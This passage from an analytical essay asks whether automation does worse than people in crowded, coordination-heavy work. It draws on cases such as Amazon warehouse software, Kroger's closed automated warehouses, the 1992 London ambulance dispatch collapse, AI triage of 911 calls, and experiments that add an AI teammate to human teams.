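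The new algorithm saved time partly by recommending larger boxes from the start for packages where workers might otherwise switch to one. Under the old algorithm, workers had kept the recommended box for about 70% of these packages, so some probably now went out in larger boxes than they needed. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) acknowledges that spending on boxes may rise, but reports that the savings from fewer packing delays are greater.

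This is strong evidence that the software worked better once it allowed for how people pack. It is much weaker evidence that people choose better boxes than the software does, because no group of workers packed without it. It also provides little evidence about coordination, because a packer who can't make the items fit would take a bigger box even when working alone.

### When overrides lose money

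Sometimes people do worse when they overrule software. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose software recommended removing certain products from stores. Merchants could overrule the software and keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores to follow the software, while the rest followed the merchants.

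The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered profits on products whose sales had levelled off or were declining, but raised them on newer products whose sales were still growing. This may be because the software had less sales history for the newer products, whereas a merchant might know that a popular car was about to reach the age when it needs a certain part.

The experiment is a useful check on the packing study, even though choosing stock is not warehouse work and these merchants weren't adjusting to one another from minute to minute. It measured whether the overrides improved results, while an override by itself shows only that a person disagreed with the software.

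### Dropped items and misplaced workers

A robot's handling errors can create coordination problems. At the rate Hudson and colleagues measured, a storing robot would drop about ten items an hour. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which covers a different Amazon robot, notes that a person may have to remove a dropped item, or that the item may interfere with nearby robots. A week-long trial of about 17,000 picks suggested that better predictions of which grips would succeed could reduce drops by 41%.

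If an item falls where the mobile robots drive, a worker may have to walk among them to fetch it. One employee told Amazon that he first activates his electronic vest, and that robots stop if they come too close to him. The vest replaces the glances and gestures people would use to avoid one another. It keeps the worker safe, but the robots lose time when they stop. The delay starts with poor handling of an item and spreads because the robots share a floor, so better grippers would prevent some of it without any change to the coordination.

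The evidence closest to the claim about informal coordination concerns software that directs people. *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a summary of another outlet's report in the Shopifreaks newsletter, describes managers who bypassed a system that decides how many people should work where. They complained that it recommended cutting staff after a brief slowdown and pulled workers away from urgent areas. Some also said it caused packages to circulate through the warehouse repeatedly instead of being dealt with the first time.

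One manager asked whether the system accounted for a tall, heavy man being much better at one job than a 67-year-old woman under five feet tall. Managers use such local knowledge constantly, but a company might hesitate to put it in software because a written rule that assigned jobs by age and size would invite complaints of discrimination. A bad staffing decision in one area could also create work in another, as with the recirculating packages.

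But these complaints come from people whose decisions the software was taking over, and they don't show how much work the warehouse lost. Managers may also hold on to workers whom another area needs more. One Amazon planning document called enforcement its "highest-leverage mechanism", which suggests the company thought the software was worth following. A fair test would alternate the software's staffing plans with the managers' and count the packages processed across the whole building.

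### Why Kroger closed three automated warehouses

On 18 November 2025, the American grocer Kroger announced that in January 2026 it would close three of its eight automated warehouses, those in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida. Kroger had been working since 2018 with Ocado, a British company whose robots pick and pack groceries. Kroger (2025) expected a charge of about $2.6 billion from the closures and from the automated network "not meeting financial expectations".

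It is easy to read this as a victory for human pickers, since Kroger planned to fill more online orders from its stores. But an automated warehouse can lose money even if its robots work well. Suppose it costs F a year to own and run, plus a for each order, while handling an order through a store costs s. The warehouse is cheaper only if the number of orders a year, n, is large enough:

n > F/(s − a)

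With invented figures of $30 million for F, $5 for a and $15 for s, the warehouse needs more than 3 million orders a year. If longer drives to distant customers add $4 to each order, it needs more than 5 million, even though the robots pick just as fast.

Kroger's decisions fit this explanation. It said it would keep using automated warehouses in areas with denser demand, and rely more on stores and delivery companies such as Instacart and DoorDash elsewhere. Stores are closer to customers, and Kroger said these services could deliver in as little as 30 minutes. Its online sales had grown by more than 10% in each of the previous five quarters, so the problem was not a general lack of online shoppers. Particle News' *Kroger Scales Back Ocado Network* reports that Kroger also cancelled an automated warehouse planned for Charlotte, North Carolina, and would pay Ocado $350 million, but that one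 in Phoenix was still due to open.

The announcement doesn't mention robots breaking down, picking the wrong groceries or working more slowly than people. A company might leave such problems out of a press release, but there is no evidence here that store staff were better at the work. Kroger also planned to try cheaper automation inside its busier stores, which suggests that it objected more to the cost and location of the large warehouses than to automation itself. If automation had failed because busy work needs informal human adjustment, the warehouses with the most orders should have been the first to close, but Kroger kept automation where demand was densest.

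## What happened when emergency dispatch was automated?

An ambulance service that automates its control room has to keep answering calls even if the new system goes wrong, whereas Kroger could close an automated warehouse and fill the orders from its stores.

Suppose a man phones to say that his mother has collapsed. The call-taker has to understand him, which is hard if he is panicking and gives a street name that is used in several parts of the city. The call's priority depends on whether she is breathing. A dispatcher then has to choose between an ambulance four minutes away, whose crew is still handing over a patient at a hospital, and a free one seven minutes away. The free crew sets off and needs directions to the right entrance of a large housing estate. Two minutes later the crew at the hospital finishes, and the dispatcher has to decide whether to send them instead to save a minute.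 Each choice also changes which ambulances are left for other patients.

Before 1992, London dispatched ambulances using paper forms. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes call-takers who wrote the details on a form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague checked for repeat calls about the same incident and passed the form to the *allocator* for one of three divisions of the city, who chose an ambulance using notes on each vehicle's last known position. Someone then phoned the ambulance station or radioed a crew already on the road. The whole process was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

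Much of this depended on informal coordination. Allocators used intuition to fill gaps in their notes. Stations and crews could decide which ambulance to send, and a station might know, for example, that one crew had just come back from a distressing job. Control room staff also solved problems together. An allocator near the radio operator could overhear that a crew was stuck in traffic, much as railway dispatchers learn from an open radio channel. The inquiry did not measure how much overhearing helped.

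The paper system was also slow. Call-takers often had to leave their desks to ask an allocator about a late ambulance, and staff relied on memory to spot repeat calls. Everyone who gave the inquiry a view on this wanted to replace paper with computers.

### London's two days without paper

The London Ambulance Service covered about 600 square miles and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Its managers wanted to automate more than any other British emergency service had. A computer would propose an ambulance for most calls, and if the ambulance was within 11 minutes of the patient, the call-taker could send it without consulting an allocator.

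The managers gave suppliers until 8 January 1992, about six months after the detailed design, although the project group noted that similar projects usually took about eighteen months. They chose a bid roughly £700,000 cheaper than the next, from a group led by a small software company that had never built a dispatch system. The group missed the deadline, and the service introduced the system piece by piece during 1992. When the service switched to full automation at 7 a.m. on 26 October, 81 reported problems remained. The service itself graded two of them as severe and 44 as problems that would make the service to patients worse.

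The computer needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the vehicle. Some reports never arrived because of radio blackspots or overloaded channels, and some crews pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one shown in the system. Staff could cope with the errors while there were few calls that morning, but the errors accumulated as calls increased.

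The computer then sent two ambulances to one incident, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free. Because it wrongly listed some ambulances as busy, it had fewer to choose from and had to search further away, which took more computing time. Whenever an ambulance's reports did not follow the expected sequence, the system generated an *exception message* for staff to resolve. Unresolved messages generated more messages, which slowed the system and pushed older ones off the top of the screen. At one point staff cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

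Patients still waiting phoned again. On 26 October, the average time to answer a call peaked at around 10 minutes. Crews arrived late to angry crowds, and the crews' frustration may have led them to miss more button presses, which gave the computer even worse information.

The repeat calls show how such a loop can grow. If each call leads on average to r more calls, then one incident produces this many calls in all, as long as r is below 1:

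1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

When 10% of calls are repeats, 100 incidents produce about 111 calls. When half are repeats, they produce 200. Slow answers lead more people to call again, and the extra calls make the answers slower. But the total number of calls in London stayed within its normal range, so the service also had too little spare capacity from the start. It carried fewer patients on each of those days than its daily average for October, although its managers blamed unusually high demand.

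### Was the cause lost coordination or bad software?

| Link in the chain | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong positions and statuses | Radio problems, missed button presses, crews in unexpected vehicles | Testing, training and management |
| Poor allocations | Mostly wrong information, plus faults in the program | Software |
| Staff could not correct the errors | No paper records, colleagues separated, little talk by radio | Lost coordination |
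| Exception messages piled up | No order of priority, and older messages scrolled out of sight | Software |
| Screens slowed down | Nobody had tested the full system under a heavy load | Software and testing |
| Phones went unanswered | Repeat calls and too few call-takers | Management, made worse by the delays |

The best evidence that coordination mattered is the inquiry's finding that the software worked the same way on 26 October, the day of the collapse, as in the preceding weeks, when it had run with variable success. In those weeks, an allocator, a radio operator and a dispatcher had worked together on each division. They had printed copies of the calls and could overrule the computer's choice of ambulance. On 26 October, managers rearranged the room, separated allocators from radio operators and removed the paper. They told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed and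 to keep radio conversations to a minimum. More of the computer's messages then got through to crews, but staff could no longer use the radio to catch its mistakes.

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to the earlier arrangement, which worked reasonably well for the next week. In effect, the service had tried the same software with human correction, then with much less, and then with more again. Managers also changed many other things, such as running all of London as a single area and adding call-takers after the collapse, so this was not a clean experiment. But the sequence is strong evidence that this faulty system needed people who could correct it, though it doesn't show that a reliable system would have needed them as much.

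Informal coordination also caused some of the errors. The stations' habit of choosing their own ambulance had helped the paper system by giving them flexibility. Managers had hoped the computer would end this habit, but some stations kept doing it, which left the wrong vehicle in the computer's records. Managers suspected some crews of sabotage, but the inquiry found only circumstantial evidence and considered sabotage at most one of many causes.

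The failure on 4 November, by contrast, was one of software and testing. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the system sent out an ambulance. Shortly after 2 a.m. the memory ran out and the system froze. The backup server did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that the service had added as a stopgap. Staff checked recordings to make sure they had lost no calls, then returned to paper. There was little disruption, because the night was quiet and staff could work without the computer.

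### How London recovered

The inquiry still recommended using computers, but introducing them in stages. The first stage would be computerised call-taking and address search, which staff already found useful, with printed forms for the allocators. The next would give allocators reliable information about where ambulances were, but still let them choose which one to send. Automatic allocation would come last, if at all, and the full system could take four years.

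Recovery was slow. According to Hansard (1994), the record of the British Parliament, the government was investing a further £14.8 million in the service in 1994–95. In January 1995 Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told MPs about another review, which followed unacceptable delays in sending an ambulance to a patient, Nasima Begum. Hansard (1995) records that the review found progress but also a "substantial agenda of further work".

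London introduced a successful replacement later in the 1990s, so the 1992 collapse is poor evidence that computers can't help run a large ambulance service. But under the inquiry's plan, people would keep choosing the ambulances for years. The success of a system that followed this plan would mainly be evidence for giving dispatchers better tools.

### Is the closest ambulance the right one?

London's computer proposed the nearest ambulance listed as free. *New Heuristics for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2024) calls this the most popular dispatch rule in the research literature. The rule gets help quickly to the current patient but does not account for the next one.

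Suppose a town has two free ambulances. One is in the centre, where 80% of calls come from, and the other is in a village, where 20% come from. Each takes 4 minutes to reach a patient in its own area and 15 to reach one in the other. A call comes from between the two, 4 minutes from the central ambulance and 7 from the village one. If the central ambulance goes and is still away when the next call comes, the next patient waits an average of 12.8 minutes. If the village ambulance goes instead, the first patient waits 3 minutes longer, but the next patient's average wait falls to 6.2 minutes.

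A program can make this trade-off across a whole city by estimating how well the remaining ambulances would cover it. One common measure of coverage is:

Σ dᵢ(1 − q^kᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of calls expected from area i, kᵢ is the number of ambulances that could reach it within the target time, and q is the chance that any one of them is busy. If q is 0.3, an area with one ambulance in range has a 70% chance of a prompt response, and an area with three has a 97% chance. Removing one ambulance lowers the chance to 91% in the area with three and to zero in the area with one.

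*Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) describes a rule that Jagtenberg and colleagues proposed in 2017, based on this measure. Among the ambulances that can arrive within the target time, the program sends the one whose absence reduces coverage least. In simulation, a much smaller share of ambulances arrived late than under the closest-ambulance rule, but the average response time was much longer. The rule treats an ambulance that arrives in one minute as no better than one that arrives just within the target, so it will send a slower ambulance to preserve coverage even when the delay may matter to the patient.

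Some proposed dispatch rules treat urgent cases differently, because a longer wait could be deadly for a patient whose heart has stopped. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a rule from 2016 that sends the closest ambulance to high-priority emergencies. For less urgent ones, it sends the least-used ambulance that can arrive within a set time.

Another approach is to move free ambulances before the next call comes. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (2025) trained a program to do this and compared it with simpler rules, which send the closest free ambulance and then return it to its own station or the nearest one. The program shortened journeys and response times, especially in areas with few calls, because the simpler rules tended to concentrate ambulances where demand was high.

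These results come from simulations and calculations, not from working control rooms. They also compare one rule with another, so they don't show that a program beats experienced dispatchers, who may already avoid sending an area's last ambulance to a minor injury. Every such rule requires accurate information about which ambulances are free and where they are, information that London's computer lacked in 1992. If that information is wrong, a sophisticated rule might do worse than a simple one that people can correct.

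Still, the simulations show a part of the job where people are likely to struggle. A dispatcher who knows the city may have a good sense of which areas are short of ambulances, but can't recalculate every area's coverage after each call.

### Software that recognises cardiac arrests

Software may also help dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest at the start of the call. During a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and the caller may have to begin chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers can give instructions for this only if they recognize the arrest. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognized during the first call.

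Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested a program that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, it estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the words spoken so far, and it could show an alert on the dispatcher's screen if that probability passed a set threshold. Over 16 months it processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests.

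| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognized | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly identified as not cardiac arrests | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The program found more cardiac arrests, but most of its alerts were false. That can happen even when a program is rarely wrong about any one call. If p is the share of calls that are cardiac arrests, s the share of arrests the program catches, and f the share of other calls it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is:

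ps/(ps + (1 − p)f)

In Copenhagen, only 0.66% of calls were for cardiac arrests. The program flagged 85% of these and 2.6% of all other calls. Because the other calls were so much more numerous, only about 18% of its alerts were correct.

To test whether the alerts helped, the researchers randomly chose which flagged calls dispatchers would see an alert for. Among the calls that turned out to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, dispatchers took an average of about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest, although the program had flagged it about 20 seconds earlier.

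The result was disappointing partly because there was little room for improvement. The trial covered only cardiac arrests that the program had caught, and dispatchers already recognized nine in ten of those. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial around a difference of about 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. A rough calculation from their figures gives a plausible range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

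Dispatchers failed to recognize 22 cardiac arrests even though an alert was on the screen. They had reason to be sceptical, since 82% of the alerts in that group were false. The program also did not explain its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could not tell whether an alert was based on something important or a misinterpreted phrase. A colleague who overheard the call could have said which words sounded worrying. Blomberg and colleagues thought in hindsight that they should have trained dispatchers more.

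If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more arrests across both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognized. That may be a good trade when ambulances are available, but a bad one when nearly all are in use.

Performance stayed about the same in the trial, so this is not a case of automation lowering it. The program did better than people at one part of the work. The trial shows that a dispatch centre can't use a program's accuracy alone to predict how much the program will improve its staff's performance.

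### AI call-takers in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems can talk to callers themselves, but so far American emergency centres seem to use them mostly for less urgent work. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) polled 740 emergency communications professionals and found that 42% of centres were using, testing or evaluating AI, including centres that had only begun to consider it. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

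An understaffed centre in Lake County, Indiana, uses an AI call-taker named AVA for non-emergency calls. AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). A similar assistant was due to start answering routine calls in the Salt Lake Valley on 4 December 2026, with trained dispatchers still taking 911 calls (KSL, *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). The police chief in Santa Maria, California, acknowledged that such a system could make errors but said other cities had used it successfully (Hanna, 2026, *Santa Maria police will use AI for non-emergency calls*).

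The number of calls handled measures how much work the AI takes from staff, not how well it does that work. People sometimes phone the non-emergency line about an emergency. If, to use invented rates, one call in 200 were an emergency and the AI passed 95% of those to a person, it would still miss about nine of the 175 emergencies in 35,000 calls. To let others judge a real system, a centre would need to publish how often the AI transfers calls, how many transfers were unnecessary, and how many emergencies it missed. The transfer rate alone isn't enough, because a low rate could mean either that the AI solves most callers' problems or that it fails to notice when someone needs a person.

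TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) reports that New Orleans uses AI on its emergency line only to screen some duplicate calls about vehicle crashes when no human call-taker is available. That could relieve the kind of overload that repeat calls caused in London. But a second caller may have new information, such as that someone is trapped, or may be describing a different crash on the same road.

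Seattle's fire department has used AI from the Danish company Corti on all its 911 medical calls since December 2023 without telling the public, according to Constantin's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (2026). The AI prompts dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line in Texas. Fire chief Harold Scoggins said in KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) that the department adopted the AI because calls were rising quickly and vehicles were limited. He confirmed that dispatchers make the final decision, but acknowledged a gap in how the department tracks the calls.

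That gap makes it hard to know whether the system works. If a caller goes to the nurse line and later needs an ambulance, someone has to connect the two events before the department can count the first decision as a mistake. Dispatchers also need to hear about such cases to learn when to reject the AI's advice. FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that city officials have considered tracking ambulance waiting times. Waiting times alone would not count patients who should have had an ambulance but never got one.

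Some callers could also get worse results than an overall error rate shows. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) describes a 2019 memo warning that AI could introduce bias based on callers' accents, disabilities and race. The department did not address the warning before it began using AI on live calls, and experts have called for it to stop using AI on those calls until it completes a public evaluation. The evaluation would have to track what happens to callers after they reach the nurse line and report missed emergencies separately for the groups named in the memo.

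## Is informal coordination really the cause?

Either lost coordination or a faulty computer system could explain why London's computerized ambulance service collapsed in October 1992. Managers had just removed the printed calls and separated the colleagues who had been catching the computer's mistakes. But the computer's information about the ambulances was also wrong, and the service had switched over to it with 81 reported problems unsolved.

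For informal coordination to be the cause, people's unwritten adjustments must improve the result, automation must block or weaken them, and the loss must outweigh any gain from the machine doing its own part better. Studies of railway radio and paper flight strips give good evidence that the adjustments are useful, but much less evidence of how large the loss is when automation ends them. If informal coordination is the cause, restoring the adjustments should remove most of the loss even if the machine gets no better at its own part.

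### What the rival explanations predict

The machine may perform worse only because its optimiser, the program that searches for a good plan, is outdated. If so, a better program with the same sensors and staff should close the gap. Box's traffic simulation fits this explanation, because the network trained on a human player outperformed SCOOT with the same kind of detector. So does the case of the police officer who outperformed a signal mainly by using longer cycles, which a signal could also use.

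A good optimiser with the wrong objective should do well on the measure its designers chose and badly on some other measure that people care about. In simulation, one ambulance rule greatly reduced the share of late arrivals but lengthened the average response time. Changing the objective should fix this kind of problem without any change in how people communicate.

Missing sensor data is hard to tell apart from lost coordination, because much of what people tell one another informally is data. Suppose a signaller hears by phone that a train's door won't close. If the route-setting program does as well as the signaller once someone types this in, the problem was missing data. If the signaller still does worse with the program than without it, because it reacts in ways nobody expects or can't quickly be made to wait, the problem is coordination, since the added data doesn't help people adjust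 to the program.

If the problem is physical difficulty, people should still outperform machines in the otherwise empty warehouse imagined earlier. If it is a poor interface, performance should improve with a version that makes the same decisions but displays them more clearly. Interface and coordination problems overlap, since a machine is hard to work with when people can't see what it will do next. But a poor interface can also hurt someone working alone, for example by letting important error messages scroll off the screen.

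Disruption from the transition should lower performance at first, then fade as people get used to the change. A new human colleague should cause a similar dip. A comparison made in the first week can't distinguish this dip from lasting harm.

Selective reporting could make automation seem to fail unusually often in these settings even if it doesn't. A count of every launch, including the successes, would settle whether it does. Without that count, one sign of selective reporting is a retelling that is more one-sided than the original, such as the later account in which Bangkok's police won "on all measures". Companies that sell automation have an incentive to publicize successes instead, so reporting can be selective in both directions.

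### An AI player joins the team

Most of these explanations are hard to tell apart in a working control room, but an experiment can separate some of them. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) is the closest test. It used Dash and Dine, a one-minute video game in which players grab ingredients from tables to complete recipes.

In the experiment described in Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board* (2024), each participant first played four rounds alone. The researchers then formed 110 two-person teams and had two teams at a time play on the same screen. Partners had to gather ingredients together, and all four players had to avoid crashing into one another. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams, and everyone played six more rounds. The researchers paid bonuses to whole teams, so people had a reason to want a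 good partner.

The researchers also planned for the possibility that any newcomer would disrupt a team. Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut's *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"* (2019) says that a third of the teams would get an AI player, a third a new person, and a third would stay the same. The working-paper version of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that they assigned both kinds of newcomer at random.

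Playing alone, the AI averaged 7.5 ingredients a round and people averaged 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the AI. Yet in the first round after the change, teams with an AI player collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their original members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last one.

If partners' solo scores added up, replacing an average person with the AI would have raised a team's score from 12.8 to 13.9, or about 9%. This estimate is rough, because players on a crowded screen get in one another's way even when they are all human. But by this estimate, the teams with the AI had not fully recovered by the last round. They scored about the same as the unchanged teams, with no visible benefit from having a much better player.

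How the teams got worse suggests that coordination was the problem. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people with an AI on their team were worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into other players more. The all-human team sharing the screen still had its original partners, but it also did worse in the first round and contributed as much to the joint loss as the AI's team did. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that this second team was disrupted only when the other team's newcomer was an AI, which counts against the idea that any change of staff would have had the same effect.

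Motivation may explain part of the loss. In surveys, 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates, and the researchers found that AI made teams less sociable, which reduced trust and effort. People who try less will collect fewer ingredients even if they never collide with anyone. Collisions are better evidence of poor coordination than a low ingredient count, but careless players also collide more.

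The losses were concentrated in low- and medium-skilled teams. Highly skilled teams gathered slightly more after an AI joined, perhaps because their routines helped them adapt. It is therefore risky to apply the 8% figure to highly skilled workers such as air traffic controllers or experienced dispatchers. However, automation in those jobs has to handle much more complex tasks than gathering fruit and vegetables, so it could still disrupt skilled teams.

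Dell'Acqua attributes the dip to a period of adjustment. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), he points out that a new human teammate also causes some disruption, and that the teams with an AI recovered fairly quickly. That supports the transition explanation, but it is compatible with the informal coordination explanation. The players had to learn to predict a new partner during the transition, so the dip came partly from having to rebuild informal coordination. In the game this took about six minutes of play. It could take much longer in a control room where difficult situations come up twice a year.

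The 2019 plan also included a comparison relevant to informal coordination. Some players would keep the same partner through the first six rounds and develop shared habits, while others would switch partners every round and rely more on talking. Perkowski and colleagues predicted that AI would be harder to introduce where teams relied on habit. But the results they later emphasized concern skill and time, so the experiment is stronger evidence about coordination in general than about informal coordination.

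A simpler experiment at the University of Newcastle used a game like Pong and matched the AI's skill to that of the human players, so a weaker AI couldn't account for differences between teams. Medical Xpress' *Evaluating human performance in competitive and collaborative human-machine teams* (2023) reports that all-human teams still did better, because people were better at understanding their partner and adjusting to help the team.

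Automation may also weaken coordination between people without replacing anyone. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, warn that machines can unintentionally suppress helpful social norms. In a follow-up, *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, Shirado et al. (2025) had 120 pairs of people steer vehicles towards each other in a game of "chicken", where each driver wants the other to give way. Some had automatic steering that prevented collisions. As the title indicates, realistic driving encouraged give and take, but people with automatic steering became more self-centred. Someone who knows the car will swerve has less reason to work things out with the other driver.

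### How a better player can make a worse team

In a relay race, the waiting runner starts accelerating before the baton arrives. Klein and colleagues note that this runner has to watch the incoming runner and may start more slowly if that runner looks tired. A coach who tried to call the exact moment would only add confusion. Suppose a robot replaces the first runner, and it runs faster but changes pace without any visible sign. The waiting runner will sometimes start too early or too late, and the team can lose more time at the handover than it gained from the robot's speed.

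According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), partners in such joint activity enter into a Basic Compact, a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, maintain their common ground and repair misunderstandings. Drivers who share a road have this kind of agreement even though they have never met and are going to different places.

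Partners have to predict one another's actions to plan their own. Teams learn to do this by working together for a long time. Machines can become harder to predict as they become more capable, because a program that adapts to each situation may do something different each time. This was the problem for the signallers who switched off automatic route setting (ARS) because they couldn't tell what it would do.

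A wrong prediction does less damage if people can redirect the machine. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers have to build in this ability from the beginning, along with ways to see what the machine is doing and will do next. London's ambulance managers instead told staff to use only the vehicles the computer proposed. Signallers redirect ARS when they place reminders on the track to restrain it, but reminders are meant for another purpose.

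Partners also need to know when one of them is in trouble. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal driving. An autopilot can compensate for ice on one wing without telling the crew, who may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. The usual remedy is an alarm set to a fixed threshold, but Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that these alarms tend to go off too early or too late. A human copilot struggling with the controls might say so long before reaching any threshold.

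If a machine is hard to predict or redirect, or gives no warning of trouble, the people around it have to watch it more closely, leave it more room or guess. Each of these costs them some of their own output. Suppose the machine adds g to the group's result by doing its own part better, and each of n people loses c by having to adjust to it. The group does worse when:

nc > g

In the Super Mario game, the AI's solo advantage was 1.1 ingredients a round, and it shared the screen with three people. If it kept that advantage, the four players together would do worse once each person lost more than about 0.37 ingredients, just under 6% of an average solo score. In dense work, more people's actions depend on what the machine does, so a machine that helps a group when few people work near it can hurt the group when many do.

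The theory is hard to test if common ground is just a name for whatever a failed team lacked. In *Reconsidering Common Ground*, Koschmann and LeBaron (2003) call common ground a troublesome notion and suggest that researchers find ways to describe joint activity without relying on it. Collisions, late handovers and missed calls are better evidence, because an observer can count them without knowing whether the team succeeded.

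### Informal coordination may not have to stay informal

The strongest objection to the claim is that informal coordination is often coordination that nobody has automated yet. Engineers can record it, as when digital flight strips pass a controller's note to the computer. A program can learn it, as Box's network learned a player's timings. Or a designer can make it unnecessary, as with platform doors that keep passengers away from moving trains. If so, people may do better where coordination is informal only until one of these things happens.

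Language models make this objection stronger. In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought no foreseeable automation could fully take part in a Basic Compact. AI can now discuss a plan and answer questions about it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble spent a day developing new product ideas. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. AI also helped technical and commercial staff propose ideas that balanced both kinds of concern, which is part of what a colleague from another department contributes. But these professionals had hours rather than seconds to work, and they could pause to type without risking a collision.

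Ju (2026), in *When Coordination Is Avoidable*, offers a formal way to decide when coordination is needed at all. The test comes from research on distributed computing, where it determines whether separate computers can get a correct answer without waiting for one another. Coordination is unnecessary for correctness if a task is *monotonic*, meaning that new events can add to earlier results but never make them wrong. Formally, let Obs(H) be the set of acceptable results after a history of events H. The task is monotonic if, whenever H₂ extends H₁:

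for every o in Obs(H₁), there is an o′ in Obs(H₂) with o ⪯ o′

Here o ⪯ o′ means that o′ keeps or refines what was in o. Ju's example of a task that fails the test is a shared budget. Two teams may spend up to 100 between them. If each commits 60 without checking, each purchase is within the limit, but together they exceed it. A later request can make an earlier one unacceptable, so the teams have to coordinate. They could split the money 50–50 in advance and stop checking, but then a team that needs 60 can't have it even when the other needs only 30.

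This refines Thompson's scheme, in which reciprocal work needs the most coordination. People need to coordinate when one person's choice can rule out another's. Two people adding items to a shopping list in response to each other are doing reciprocal work, but neither person's additions make the other's wrong.

Ju classified 65 common business workflows and found 74% of them monotonic. The other 17 all involved sharing something limited, such as money, staff or stock. A language model classified 42% of 13,417 tasks from a database of American occupations as monotonic. Ju also gave AI agents four tasks with shared limits, and without coordination they never produced a valid answer. Adding an AI coordinator largely fixed this, but across all ten tasks in the experiment, the coordinated runs used 2.3 to 4.4 times as much text.

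The percentages depend on how one divides the work. When Ju reclassified ten workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. But the test gives a fairly clear answer for automation in crowded settings. Green time at a junction, a stretch of track, a block of airspace and an ambulance are all limited resources that several people need at once, so somebody or something has to coordinate their use.

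This does not show that the coordination has to be informal. A railway interlocking, for example, coordinates the use of track without relying on informal cues between people. The criterion also covers only correctness, as Ju acknowledges, whereas much of the human advantage in these cases is speed. Two signal plans can both prevent collisions while one makes drivers wait twice as long.

Giving the whole job to one agent is another way to avoid coordination. In *CooperBench* (2026), AI coding agents succeeded about 30% less often when two shared a pair of tasks than when one did both. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examines when a strong agent does better alone. This approach suits software because one agent can handle all the code, but no single agent can control a city's drivers, who will keep making their own decisions.

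The objection therefore refutes the idea that machines can never handle informal coordination. But someone has to notice an informal practice before an engineer can record or replace it, and the American railway workers generally didn't mention theirs, even in interviews. A service that automates before discovering such a practice will do worse until it discovers it.

### Which cases support the claim?

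For each case where automation did worse than people or drew complaints, the table lists the rival explanations that fit well or partly. The other explanations fit poorly or have little evidence.

| Case | Rivals that fit well | Rivals that fit partly | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| London ambulances, 26 October 1992 | Missing data, poor interface, cost of transition | Outdated optimiser, selective reporting | Fairly strong |
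| AI player in Super Mario | Cost of transition | Wrong objective | Fairly strong, but the loss was brief |
| Bangkok police and fixed signals, 1987 | Outdated optimiser, missing data | Cost of transition, selective reporting | Moderate |
| Self-driving trains in the Dutch simulation | Poor interface, cost of transition | Outdated optimiser | Weak |
| British signallers' complaints about ARS | Missing data, poor interface | Outdated optimiser, selective reporting | Weak |
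| Amazon managers and staffing software | Missing data, selective reporting | Wrong objective | Weak |
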